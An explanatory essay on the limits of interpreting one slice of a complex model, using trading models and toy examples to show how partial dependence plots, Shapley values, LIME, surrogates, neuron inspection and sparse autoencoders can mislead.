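# Why understanding part of a large model can give false confidence: the case of trading models

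## How a trading model works and what it means to inspect one slice of it

A trading model is a program that uses market data to forecast how prices will move, so that a firm can buy what it expects to rise and sell what it expects to fall. Trading firms once relied mostly on short formulas that a person could read from end to end. Many now also use neural networks, which nobody can read that way because their behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically. Jane Street, a large trading firm, calls deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) the future of quantitative trading on its recruiting page *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, which also mentions tens of thousands of high-end graphics processors. One of its Texas data centres holds 4,032 of them, according to Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center*. Hudson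 River Trading, a competitor, also uses AI for short-term price predictions, as its head of AI research discussed on Odd Lots' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI*.

The people who run trading models still want to know what the models will do. They mostly study one input's effect, one trade or one circuit inside the network at a time. How much they can learn about the whole model from one of these pieces depends on what the model consists of.

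### From market data to profit or loss

Start with about the smallest model that could work. It takes one number per stock, the percentage change in the stock's price over the past month. Statisticians call an input like this a predictor. Suppose past data show that stocks tend to give back about a tenth of last month's move. Then the entire model is:

forecast for next month = −0.1 × last month's return

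Linear regression fits a formula, a weighted sum of predictors, to past data. One such formula gives a stock that fell 6% last month a forecast of +0.6%.

A second rule turns the forecast into a position, meaning how much of the stock to hold. For example, the rule might be to buy $100,000 worth whenever the forecast exceeds the cost of trading. That cost includes fees, the gap between the buying and selling prices, and the amount a large order itself moves the price. If buying and later selling costs 0.2%, the firm expects to gain $600 and pay $200, which leaves $400. That $400 shows up only as an average over a great many trades, because a single stock commonly moves 5% in a month. A 5% rise would make the firm $4,800, and a 5% fall would lose it $5,200.

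Real trading research has the same stages and more ways to go wrong. In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at Jane Street, discussed them with Ron Minsky, who co-leads the firm's technology group, in *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the firm's podcast Signals and Threads. Errors can enter unnoticed when the data is collected. A researcher who tests an idea only on stocks that exist today has left out every company that went bust, which makes almost any rule for buying stocks look better than it is. Errors can also enter when the model moves into live trading. Minsky pointed out that the research may be done in a spreadsheet or a Python notebook, while the production system does the mathematics in a totally different way. The model used for trading may therefore differ slightly from the one that was studied.

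To judge a model, researchers test it out-of-sample, on data that played no part in building or choosing it. For example, they might fit the −0.1 on returns up to 2015, then score the forecasts from 2016 onward. They usually summarize the profits with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, normally stated per year. A strategy that earns 8% when Treasury bills pay 3%, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. That is respectable, but it takes years of data to distinguish from luck. The t-statistic, which is the average return divided by the uncertainty in that average, is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The conventional threshold is 2, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about sixteen years of data to reach it.

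Alpha is the return left after subtracting known sources of return, such as the market's rise. If a fund moves one-for-one with the market and gains 12% while the market gains 10%, its alpha is 2%. A regime is a period in which market relations stay roughly stable. The calm of late 2019 and the panic of March 2020 belong to different regimes. A spurious association is a relation in the data that comes from chance, leakage (information the model could not have had at the time) or a confounder (a third factor that affects both things). It may not hold in new data. Eric Mannes, who helps lead Jane Street's work on outside data, gives an example of leakage in Signals and Threads' *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026). Data vendors correct old records, so a researcher who tests a strategy on the corrected version is using information that was not available on the dates of the simulated trades.

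### Why markets are hard to learn from

Cho said a colleague compared training a trading model to training a language model on a hundred times as much data, made up of "one unit of useful data and 99 units of garbage", with nobody knowing which is which. The standard measure of forecast accuracy is R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, put the best machine-learning models' out-of-sample R² at 1–2% for monthly market returns. Even if its −0.1 were exactly right, the toy model would have an R² of about 1% and predict the direction of the next move correctly only around 53% of the time.

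Slight predictive power can still make money when a firm repeats the bet every day. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) makes this point about its daily forecasts for S&P 500 stocks, which use signals from foreign markets. Ordinary regression had an out-of-sample R² below zero for every stock, meaning it did worse than a naive forecast. At least one of four machine-learning methods scored above zero for 56.2% of the stocks, but each method alone did so for only 7.7% to 35.8%. Trying four methods also gives each stock four chances of a lucky result.

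A bad score doesn't prove that there was nothing to find, either. Chen and colleagues split a model's error into noise that no model could predict and estimation error, the model's own failure to learn the pattern from limited data. They then derive a quantity L, computed from the predictors and the fitting method, which sets a minimum for that second part. A model trained on pure noise should score an R² of about −L out-of-sample, so a model that does less badly than that has caught something. The bound, which holds for large samples, is:

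true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

With made-up numbers, an out-of-sample R² of −20% and an L of 50% give 0.3/1.5, so at least 20% of the variation is predictable in principle. For US market returns, the paper's estimated floor is also 20%, even though it comes from models whose own out-of-sample R² was negative. That is far above the 1–2% that working models achieve, and it is an inference about a pattern nobody has yet captured. With many predictors and few months of data, much of what a model has learned is fitted noise, and someone inspecting the model can explain that noise accurately without realizing it is noise.

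Markets also change after a model is built. Cho remarked that recognising handwritten digits stays the same task for decades, whereas a financial crisis seems to happen roughly every year. Some changes break assumptions that nobody knew they had made. On April 20, 2020, with storage filling up in Cushing, Oklahoma, a contract for the delivery of crude oil there settled below zero. Mannes recalled in the 2026 Signals and Threads interview that trading and risk systems were built to assume a positive price. Some firms that would normally have bought may have been unable to send orders, because their software could not handle a loss of more than 100%. It was also unclear how a model of oil-company shares should use that day's oil price as an input.

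The last difficulty is that other traders trade on a pattern until it fades, whereas an effect in physics persists after someone discovers it. Minsky and Mannes call markets "anti-inductive" for this reason. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, measured the fading for about 200 stock-market signals from academic journals. For each signal, they took a portfolio that buys the stocks at one end of the signal's ranking and bets against those at the other. The table gives the median return per month, before trading costs, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

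| Period | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

Most large investors operate in the bottom right-hand corner. The median Sharpe ratio there was 0.11, and at that level it would take about three centuries to reach a t-statistic of 2. The median alpha was 9 basis points a month, while earlier work that Chen and Welch cite implies trading costs near 20 basis points a month for portfolios like these. They conclude that the patterns were real and that investors have since traded them away. That may well be right, but the decline alone can't establish it. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that changes in volatility, costs or the rewards for bearing risk can produce the same curve, as can chance.

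Newer methods face the same pressure, with mixed results so far. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tracked a strategy that used TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting network, and retuned it every week. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The paper attributes the decline to the market adapting, although the publication of TimesFM had no visible effect on the ratio. By contrast, *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports an AI agent that earned statistically significant alpha at daily frequency in 2025–2026, long after daily profits from the older patterns had mostly disappeared. So there are still patterns to find, but no one knows how long any of them will last.

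### From formulas to deep networks

When Cho started at Jane Street, about a decade before the 2025 Signals and Threads interview, the tools were crude and a researcher could understand everything, including what each column in the dataset meant, what went into the regression, and how to write the model from scratch. Data were scarce, so researchers held back little for testing. They protected themselves by keeping the model simple and being careful about how many ideas they tried. Cho said this can look like sloppy data science today, and that such sloppiness is fatal with large datasets and complex models. A team using them has to keep its test data strictly separate and watch for colleagues exploring similar ideas, since what one group has learned from the test data can leak into another group's choices.

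Minsky replied that both approaches are equally disciplined but apply the discipline in different places. Researchers with little data restrict which models they consider, while those with a lot of data and a model they can't see into control the data and the evaluation instead. Mannes's interview a year later adds a reason to control the data carefully: stronger models are much better at exploiting information leaked from the future, which is worthless in live trading.

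Traders lose the ability to step in when they make this switch. Cho's example was the pandemic. If a model is simple and its users understand why an effect exists, they may have a view on how the model should change after such a shock, and may even be confident enough to alter its coefficients by hand. In the toy model, suppose the −0.1 exists because investors overreact to bad news and prices then bounce back. In March 2020 investors were not overreacting to the bad news about airlines, so a trader could set the coefficient to zero for airlines that afternoon. A deep network has no single number that the trader could change in this way. Minsky suggested the term "interventional interpretability" for understanding a model well enough to work out how to change it when the world changes.

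Cho offered the pandemic as a scenario without citing a trade or result, and Minsky conceded that such an event gives a sample of one, so the interview is not evidence that hand adjustment makes money. It does explain why people at a firm with excellent test procedures still want to look inside their models. Held-out data from 2015 to 2019 can show that a network works in markets like those of that period, but it provides little information about how the network will perform when markets suddenly change.

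### Slices, faithfulness and coverage

A slice is one part of a model that someone inspects on its own, such as one input's effect, one period's trades or one internal component. For the toy model, the slice is the whole model. Now suppose a network has learned a slightly more complex rule that multiplies last month's return by −0.1 in quiet months and by +0.1 in turbulent months. A researcher who studies only quiet months will conclude that the model predicts that a tenth of last month's move will reverse.

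The quality of the researcher's explanation depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model actually computes. In quiet months the match is perfect. Without the model's formula, one has to test faithfulness indirectly, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a sensible test based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees an answer with and without its explanation, then guesses the model's output on a slightly altered case. The researcher's explanation passes if the altered case is another quiet month and fails if it is a turbulent one, so the result depends on which inputs count as related. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the choice of measure matters too, because existing measures can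 rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

An explanation can be correct but account for only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates correctness from completeness for this reason, though it admits that the two are hard to assess in isolation. Coverage is the share of the model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for, and it depends on which inputs are included and how behaviour is measured, so both must be stated. Suppose nine months in ten are quiet, with stocks moving 2%, and in the tenth they move 10%. The network's forecasts are then 0.2% in size in a quiet month and 1% in the turbulent one. The researcher's explanation holds only in the quiet months, so it covers 90% of the behaviour counted by months, 64% counted by the total size of the forecasts (1.8 out of 2.8), and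 26% counted by their squared size, which is the weighting R² uses. In the turbulent month the explanation gets the sign wrong, so after a 10% fall the researcher expects the model to buy, but it sells.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, requires an explanation to stay useful beyond the few examples on which it was found, and warns that a simplified explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs. In the trading model, turbulence is one such variable.

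The researcher mistakenly inferred that understanding one part of the model was enough to know what the model would do. People often make this inference, usually without stating it, and it is sound for a one-line regression. It also concerns only the model's behavior, so someone could correctly predict every forecast the model makes and still lose money on all of them.

Someone can soundly infer what the model will do from an explanation of one slice only if the explanation is faithful to the slice and the slice works the same way in the running model as it did under inspection, whatever the other parts are doing. Coverage also has to be high on the inputs that matter, measured by what is at stake, which in trading is usually money. New inputs have to resemble the inspected ones, and the model can't have been retrained since the inspection. Predicting trades also requires understanding the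 rule that turns forecasts into positions.

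## Inspecting inputs and outputs: one variable, one trade or a simpler copy

The easiest way to inspect a model is to change its inputs and record its outputs, which analysts can do with any model without knowing its internals. They mostly use four tools. Partial dependence plots show how the average forecast changes with one predictor, Shapley values divide one forecast among its predictors, local explanations approximate the model around one trade, and surrogates approximate the whole model with a simpler one.

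One very small model is enough to show how all four work and how they go wrong. Its forecast is

f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2

Here x1 is a stock's return last week in percent, and x2 is +1 when the market is calm and −1 when it is stressed. Last week's return averages zero, calm and stressed days are equally common, and the two predictors are independent. In calm markets the model follows momentum, predicting that last week's winners will keep rising. In stressed markets it predicts that they will fall back. (A real model would forecast only a small fraction of last week's return, but the scale doesn't matter here.) The forecast is always as large as last week's move, so x1 sets the size of every trade.

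### Partial dependence

Friedman, a statistician, introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). To draw one for last week's return, an analyst takes, say, 1,000 past days and overwrites last week's return with −5% on all of them, leaving the market state as it was. The average of the model's forecasts on those altered days is the height of the curve at −5%. Repeating this at −4%, −3% and so on traces the rest of the curve. Over N days, the formula is:

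PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, x2 on day i)

The plot shows only how the average forecast would change if last week's return had been v on every day. In the example, setting the return to −5% produces a forecast of −5 on half of the days and +5 on the other half, so the average is zero. The average is also zero at every other value, so the plot is flat. The plot for the market state is flat too, because last week's return averages zero. An analyst who saw only these two plots would conclude that the model ignores all of its inputs.

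Friedman warned that a set of these plots can seldom give a comprehensive picture of a model. But in the same paper he wrote that a plot completely describes a predictor's role when the model multiplies a function of that predictor by a function of the others, as this model does. However, the plot shows x1 times the average of x2, which is zero here. If nine days in ten were calm, the average would be 0.8, and the same model's plot would be a rising line that looks like momentum.

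So a flat curve can mean either that the predictor has no influence or that opposite effects have cancelled out, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. (That paper is mainly about how someone can manipulate these plots on purpose.) In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed skipping the averaging and drawing one line per observation. In the example, half of the lines slope up and half slope down, so the opposite effects are easy to see.

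Goldstein and colleagues tried this on simulated data with almost the same structure, where one predictor's effect was +5 or −5 depending on the sign of another. The partial dependence plot of their fitted model was flat, while the individual lines clearly rose or fell. They found a milder case in real data on Boston house prices. The average predicted price hardly changed with the age of the homes, but it rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. To see this, they had to pick the number of rooms as a candidate and colour the lines by it. The lines show that a predictor interacts with something but not what it interacts with, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) note in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. With several hundred predictors, finding the other one takes a long search.

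Overwriting a predictor causes a different problem when predictors are related. Suppose the model also uses last month's return, which includes last week. If the analyst sets last week's return to −20% on a day when the monthly return was +5%, the return over the rest of the month must have been +31%. The model was trained on almost no such days, so its output is a guess, and the plot averages that guess with the other outputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy as inputs. Testing the importance of pregnancy this way means evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

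Hooker and Mentch measured this problem in a closely related method, permutation importance, which shuffles one predictor's values between rows and records how much the model's error grows. They generated data from a formula with ten predictors, so they knew every true weight, and gave two of the predictors a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on these data ranked the correlated pair above three other predictors with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. They ranked the predictors correctly when the pair was uncorrelated, and linear regression did so in both cases. The misranking therefore comes from combining flexible models with correlated predictors, as modern trading research often does. Hooker and Mentch suggest retraining the model without the predictor, or shuffling its values only in ways that preserve its relation to the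 others.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the version called SHAP, which treats the predictors as the players and one forecast as the winnings. The calculation starts from the average forecast, with every predictor unknown. It then reveals the predictors one by one and records how much the forecast changes at each step. The order matters, so each predictor's share is its average change over all possible orders:

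φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of predictors, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out predictor i, and v(S) is the average forecast when only the predictors in S are known. The factorial factor is the fraction of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before i.

On a calm day after the stock rose 4%, the forecast is +4. Revealing the return first changes nothing, since the market could still be in either state, and then revealing the market state adds 4. In the opposite order, the market state adds nothing and the return adds 4. Averaging the two orders gives each predictor a share of 2. For this model, the split is always equal.

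The shares always add up to the forecast minus the average forecast, which makes them look like a set of accounts. They are much less useful for working out what the model would do next:

| Last week's return | Market | Forecast | Share of return | Share of market state | Change in forecast if the return were 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | calm | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| −4 | stressed | +4 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
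| +4 | stressed | −4 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

A trader who reads that last week's return contributed +2 to the forecast can't tell whether the model bought the stock because it rose or because it fell. After a 4% fall in a stressed market, the return's contribution is positive, even though a higher return would have lowered the forecast. When the return is zero, its contribution is zero, even though a small change in the return would change the forecast by the same amount.

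Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any method, including SHAP, whose shares add up in this way and that handles purely additive models one predictor at a time. For flexible models such as neural networks, the shares can be no better than random guessing for telling whether a small increase in a predictor raises or lowers the output, because very different models can have identical shares. For example, the formula 0.5 × x1 + 2 × x2 also forecasts +4 on the calm day after a 4% rise, with shares of 2 and 2. If the market turned stressed, this formula's forecast would drop to 0, while the original model's would drop to −4.

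The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that Shapley values usually mislead, though Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. People do make the inference that the theorem rules out. The paper quotes a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. For example, replacing a 4% rise with a 5% rise shows what the model would have forecast in that case.

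The equal split also hides that neither predictor does anything without the other. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls this kind of split "less informative", and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that individual Shapley values can't show whether predictors reinforce or duplicate each other. Extended versions of Shapley values add a term for each pair of predictors. In the example, they would correctly give the whole 4 to the pair and 0 to each predictor alone. But the explanation gets long, because a model with 300 predictors has 44,850 pairs.

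The phrase "when only the predictors in S are known" also leaves open how to fill in the other predictors, since the model can't run without them. Interventional methods use values from other days, chosen without regard to the known predictors, which brings back the impossible combinations. Conditional methods use values that fit with the known ones. These combinations are realistic, but a predictor that the model never uses can get a share because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, then suggested assuming that predictors are independent to make it easier to compute.

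Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. One of their arguments also applies to the trading model. Suppose the data team adds a second stress indicator that always agrees with the existing one. Under the conditional method, the share credited to last week's return rises from a half to two-thirds and each indicator gets a sixth, even though the model's forecasts are all unchanged.

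The interventional method has a similar problem. Suppose the team adds a column that contains x1 × x2. One model might copy that column while another multiplies x1 by x2 itself. They would make the same trade on every possible day, but the interventional method would assign the whole share to the new column in the first model and half each to x1 and x2 in the second. Molnar and colleagues describe such methods as true to the model but not to the data, and the two models do work differently. Showing that difference is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't much help a trader who wants to know why the firm bought the stock.

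Computing the shares used to be an obstacle as well. Twenty predictors have about a million subsets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Software now avoids the full calculation by sampling. Risk.net's article *The AI explainability barrier is lowering* reports that most analyses take minutes, and quotes Daniele Bianchi, a finance professor at Queen Mary University of London, as saying of such tools that "there are no excuses any more". Bianchi also calls them imperfect and recommends using several together. Shapley values are still as easy to misread, because faster computation does not fix the problems above.

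### Explaining a single trade

Traders often want to know about one trade, usually one that lost money. The best-known tool for this is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes up many variations of the case in question, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. It then fits a short linear formula g to the results, choosing the one that minimizes

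Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variations z, π(z) weights each variation by its closeness to the trade, and Ω(g) penalizes long formulas. The weights in g are the explanation. They describe the simple formula that best imitates the model near this trade, so they depend on what counts as near.

For the earlier trade, made on a calm day after a 4% rise, the explanation depends on how much weight the stressed variations carry. If all the variations keep the market calm, the formula is x1, which fits perfectly, and the explanation is pure momentum. If stressed variations carry a fifth of the total weight, the coefficient on last week's return falls to 0.6. If they carry half, it falls to zero, and the explanation for the whole trade is the calm market. The usual check on the fit won't catch this, because with returns spread about one percentage point around 4%, the formula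 that ignores last week's return still accounts for 94% of the variation in the model's output.

Suppose an analyst explains fifty trades, all from a long calm stretch, and varies the inputs only within calm conditions. In all fifty explanations the model appears to follow momentum, and the fit is perfect. Like the researcher who studied only quiet months, the analyst now expects the opposite of what the model does in stressed markets. Ribeiro and colleagues say that fidelity near one case does not imply fidelity everywhere. They also provide a procedure for picking a representative set of cases to explain, but it can only pick from the data it is given, which here include no stressed days.

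The variations are random, so the explanation can also change from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Anyone can check how much an explanation varies by running it ten times.

Local explanations are much better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the prediction for one post rested on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. That one explanation was enough to show that the accuracy figure couldn't be trusted. Explaining a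 single trade could likewise reveal that a model relies on a data field that the vendor filled in afterwards, but finding no such fault in fifty trades wouldn't show that the model never does so.

### A simpler copy of the model

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. The analyst runs the original on a large set of inputs, records its forecasts, and fits a small decision tree or a linear formula to those forecasts instead of to actual market returns. If the surrogate also matches the original well on fresh inputs, the analyst reads the tree or formula. Bianchi told Risk.net about using the technique in research on trading costs, first training a neural network and then a surrogate to interpret it.

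A linear surrogate for the example model fails, but the failure is easy to notice. When calm and stressed days are equally common, the best linear formula is zero everywhere and explains none of the variation in the forecasts. A decision tree can also fail, even though a tree that splits on the market state and then on last week's return could approximate the model very well. Standard software builds a tree one split at a time, choosing the split that reduces the error most. In this model no single split reduces the error, because the average forecast is zero in calm markets, in stressed markets and at every level of last week's return. Any first split the software makes would therefore be due to chance patterns in the sample.

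A surrogate that fits well is more dangerous. Suppose 95% of days are calm. The best linear copy is then 0.9 × x1, which explains 81% of the variation in the model's forecasts and gets their direction right on 95% of days. Most people would accept this copy and describe the model as a momentum strategy. But the copy is wrong on every stressed day, when its trades are the opposite of the model's. Adding an x1 × x2 term would fix this completely, but the analyst would have to think of including it.

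### A test where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real trading model, so it is hard to tell which tool to believe. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by using a problem already understood in finance. The Heston model, a standard description of how a stock's price and volatility move together, has five parameters. Given these, it produces a price for any option, which is a contract to buy or sell the stock at a set price (the strike) by a set date (the maturity). Traders express option prices as implied volatilities, the volatilities that would justify those prices.

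Brigo and colleagues trained two networks to infer the Heston model's parameters from option prices. They generated 10,000 sets of parameters, computed 88 implied volatilities for each (11 strikes at 8 maturities), and trained on 8,500 of the sets. One network was fully connected, with every unit linked to every unit in the next layer. The other was convolutional, a design from image recognition that slides small filters over the grid of volatilities. The fully connected network did better despite having about half as many trainable settings. Its average test error for the starting level of variance was 1.07%, against 6.47% for the convolutional network.

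The authors then compared Shapley values with LIME and two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace an output back through the network's layers. Averaged over the 1,500 test cases, the options LIME marked as important seemed randomly scattered over the grid, and LIME could give different answers for the same case on different runs. The Shapley values mostly matched what the theory suggests. For example, the starting variance should depend on short-maturity options with strikes near the current price, and in the fully connected network it did. In the convolutional network, it also depended on longer maturities, and the volatility of volatility depended mainly on strikes near the current price, when it should depend on strikes far from it. The Shapley values therefore looked more sensible for the fully connected network, which was also the more accurate of the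 two.

Brigo and colleagues conclude that "global" methods, by which they mean Shapley values, beat local ones. In KeAi's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), a publisher's summary of the journal version, Brigo describes the local explanations as often "unstable or financially unintuitive". The instability is a genuine mark against LIME. The rest of the comparison is weaker than it sounds:

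- The authors judged explanations by whether they fit financial intuition and did not test whether they matched what the networks compute. Neighbouring options carry much the same information, so a network could reach the right parameter by an odd route, and a faithful explanation of it would look odd.
- They broke the Shapley values down by parameter but left doing the same for the local methods to future work. It is hard to compare a total over five parameters with an intuition about one.
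- They removed the correlations between inputs for the fully connected network only. Correlated inputs are exactly what distorts Shapley values, so this could account for some of the difference between the two networks.

Calling Shapley values global is also doubtful. A Shapley value explains one forecast, and Molnar and colleagues classify it as a local method. Brigo and colleagues got a global result by averaging Shapley values over the test cases, and they did the same for LIME. The study supports using Shapley values to compare networks on a well-understood problem. But it used clean synthetic data, and a trading desk has neither clean data nor a theory of what the explanation should look like.

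### What sampling outputs can miss

All four tools work by running a model on a sample of inputs. A puzzle published by Jane Street shows how badly this can fail. The company released a neural network, with all of its weights, and challenged people to work out what it does. The network takes a piece of text and outputs 0 for almost any input, such as "vegetable dog".

The network computes the MD5 hash of the text, a 16-byte fingerprint that is easy to calculate and very hard to reverse, and outputs 1 only when all 16 bytes match a stored value. The designers also made sure that nobody could find the right text by using the usual training methods to work backwards from a nonzero output. An analyst who fed the network a million random phrases would almost certainly get a million zeros. Every partial dependence plot would be flat, and every Shapley value and every weight in every local explanation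 would be zero. A surrogate that always outputs 0 would match the network perfectly on fresh samples.

Alex, the student whose solution Jane Street describes, found it by reading the weights. They were all whole numbers, so a person must have set them by hand, and the last two layers tested whether two 16-byte numbers were equal. Alex spent days trying to solve the rest with general-purpose solvers and failed, even after cutting about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Then Alex noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, asked ChatGPT which hash functions work in 32 blocks, and compared the candidates with the network's intermediate values until MD5 matched. The answer was two English words. It was not among the 100 million pairs made from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but a longer list contained it.

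Jane Street built this network to be hard, and a trained trading model is unlikely to contain a hash function, but the same sampling arithmetic applies to both. If n independent random inputs all produce the same behaviour, an analyst can say with 95% confidence only that exceptions are rarer than about 3 in n. Five years of daily data is roughly 1,260 days, so it can't rule out a different behaviour that appears on one day in 420. Market days also aren't independent, so even more frequent exceptions could be missed. Days like the one in April 2020 when oil settled below zero are much rarer than one in 420.

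Looking inside the network also gave Alex an incomplete account at first. Alex had found that the network's core computes an MD5 hash, which seemed to describe it fully, but then discovered that the network produced the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days tracing the error to the first seven layers, where the network stores the length of the text incorrectly. Thinking the bug might be the key to the puzzle, Alex wrote to Jane Street, which replied that it was unintentional.

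## Inspecting the inside of the network: neurons, internal features and circuits

Alex could solve the Jane Street puzzle by reading the weights because a person had set them by hand. In an ordinary network, training sets the weights, and they look like random decimals even when the network performs well. Researchers therefore mostly study activations, the numbers that a network's units produce on a particular input. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

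The units are also called neurons. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, such as turning negative values into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Most of the public research is on language models, because many of them have weights that anyone can download.

### Reading a neuron from its strongest inputs

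The simplest method is to run the network on a large dataset, pick a neuron, and look at the inputs that activate it most. If the top ten have something in common, the analyst assumes that the neuron detects it.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which inputs most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the strongest inputs were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have reached a clear answer about what the neuron responded to and had no reason to doubt it.

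Two people judged each list of ten sentences. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons tested, but both also found one for 82% of randomly chosen directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. When the sentences were drawn at random, both found a pattern in 14% of lists. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. Whichever direction an analyst picks, the ten sentences furthest along it in one dataset are likely to lie close together, so they share a topic. Some neurons tracked something more general. In roughly a quarter of the word and neuron pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction within a single dataset.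 Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

Market data has the same kind of neighbourhoods, since days in the same month resemble each other. Suppose a neuron's ten strongest days between 2015 and 2019 all fell in August 2015, when Chinese stocks crashed. That list would not be enough to show that the neuron responds to events in China, because many random directions might produce a similar list. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which for a trading network would mean several periods.

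### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons are also hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network designed to separate these concepts.

Researchers usually attach SAEs to transformers, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers known as the residual stream. One part of the layer, made up of attention heads, moves information between words. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers for each word separately. An SAE takes the residual stream h at one layer and rebuilds it from a much longer list z:

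z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ h

The entries of z are the internal features. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, h has 768 numbers and a typical z has 24,576. The function φ leaves most of them at zero on any given input. Training chooses the weights W and offsets b to make this quantity small:

‖h − SAE(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes the total size of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which applies SAEs to language models in finance, uses these two terms. Some other designs keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero.

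A transcoder has the same structure but imitates what the MLP does to its input:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

Researchers commonly label a feature by asking a language model to summarize the inputs that activate it. The labels therefore depend on which text the researchers use, as the interpretations of BERT's neurons did.

An SAE or transcoder also only approximates part of the model, so someone who reads its features is reading an approximation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much the features change when a sentence is reworded. They picked a target word in each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, choosing words with many meanings to make the test hard. They reworded the text before the target by swapping one word for a synonym, swapping every content word, or having a language model rewrite the sentence.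 Then they compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the rewording.

The table gives the average overlap across layers for SAEs and transcoders from five model families. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. An index of 0.54 means about 14 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means four or five did.

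| Model | Copy | One synonym | All content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
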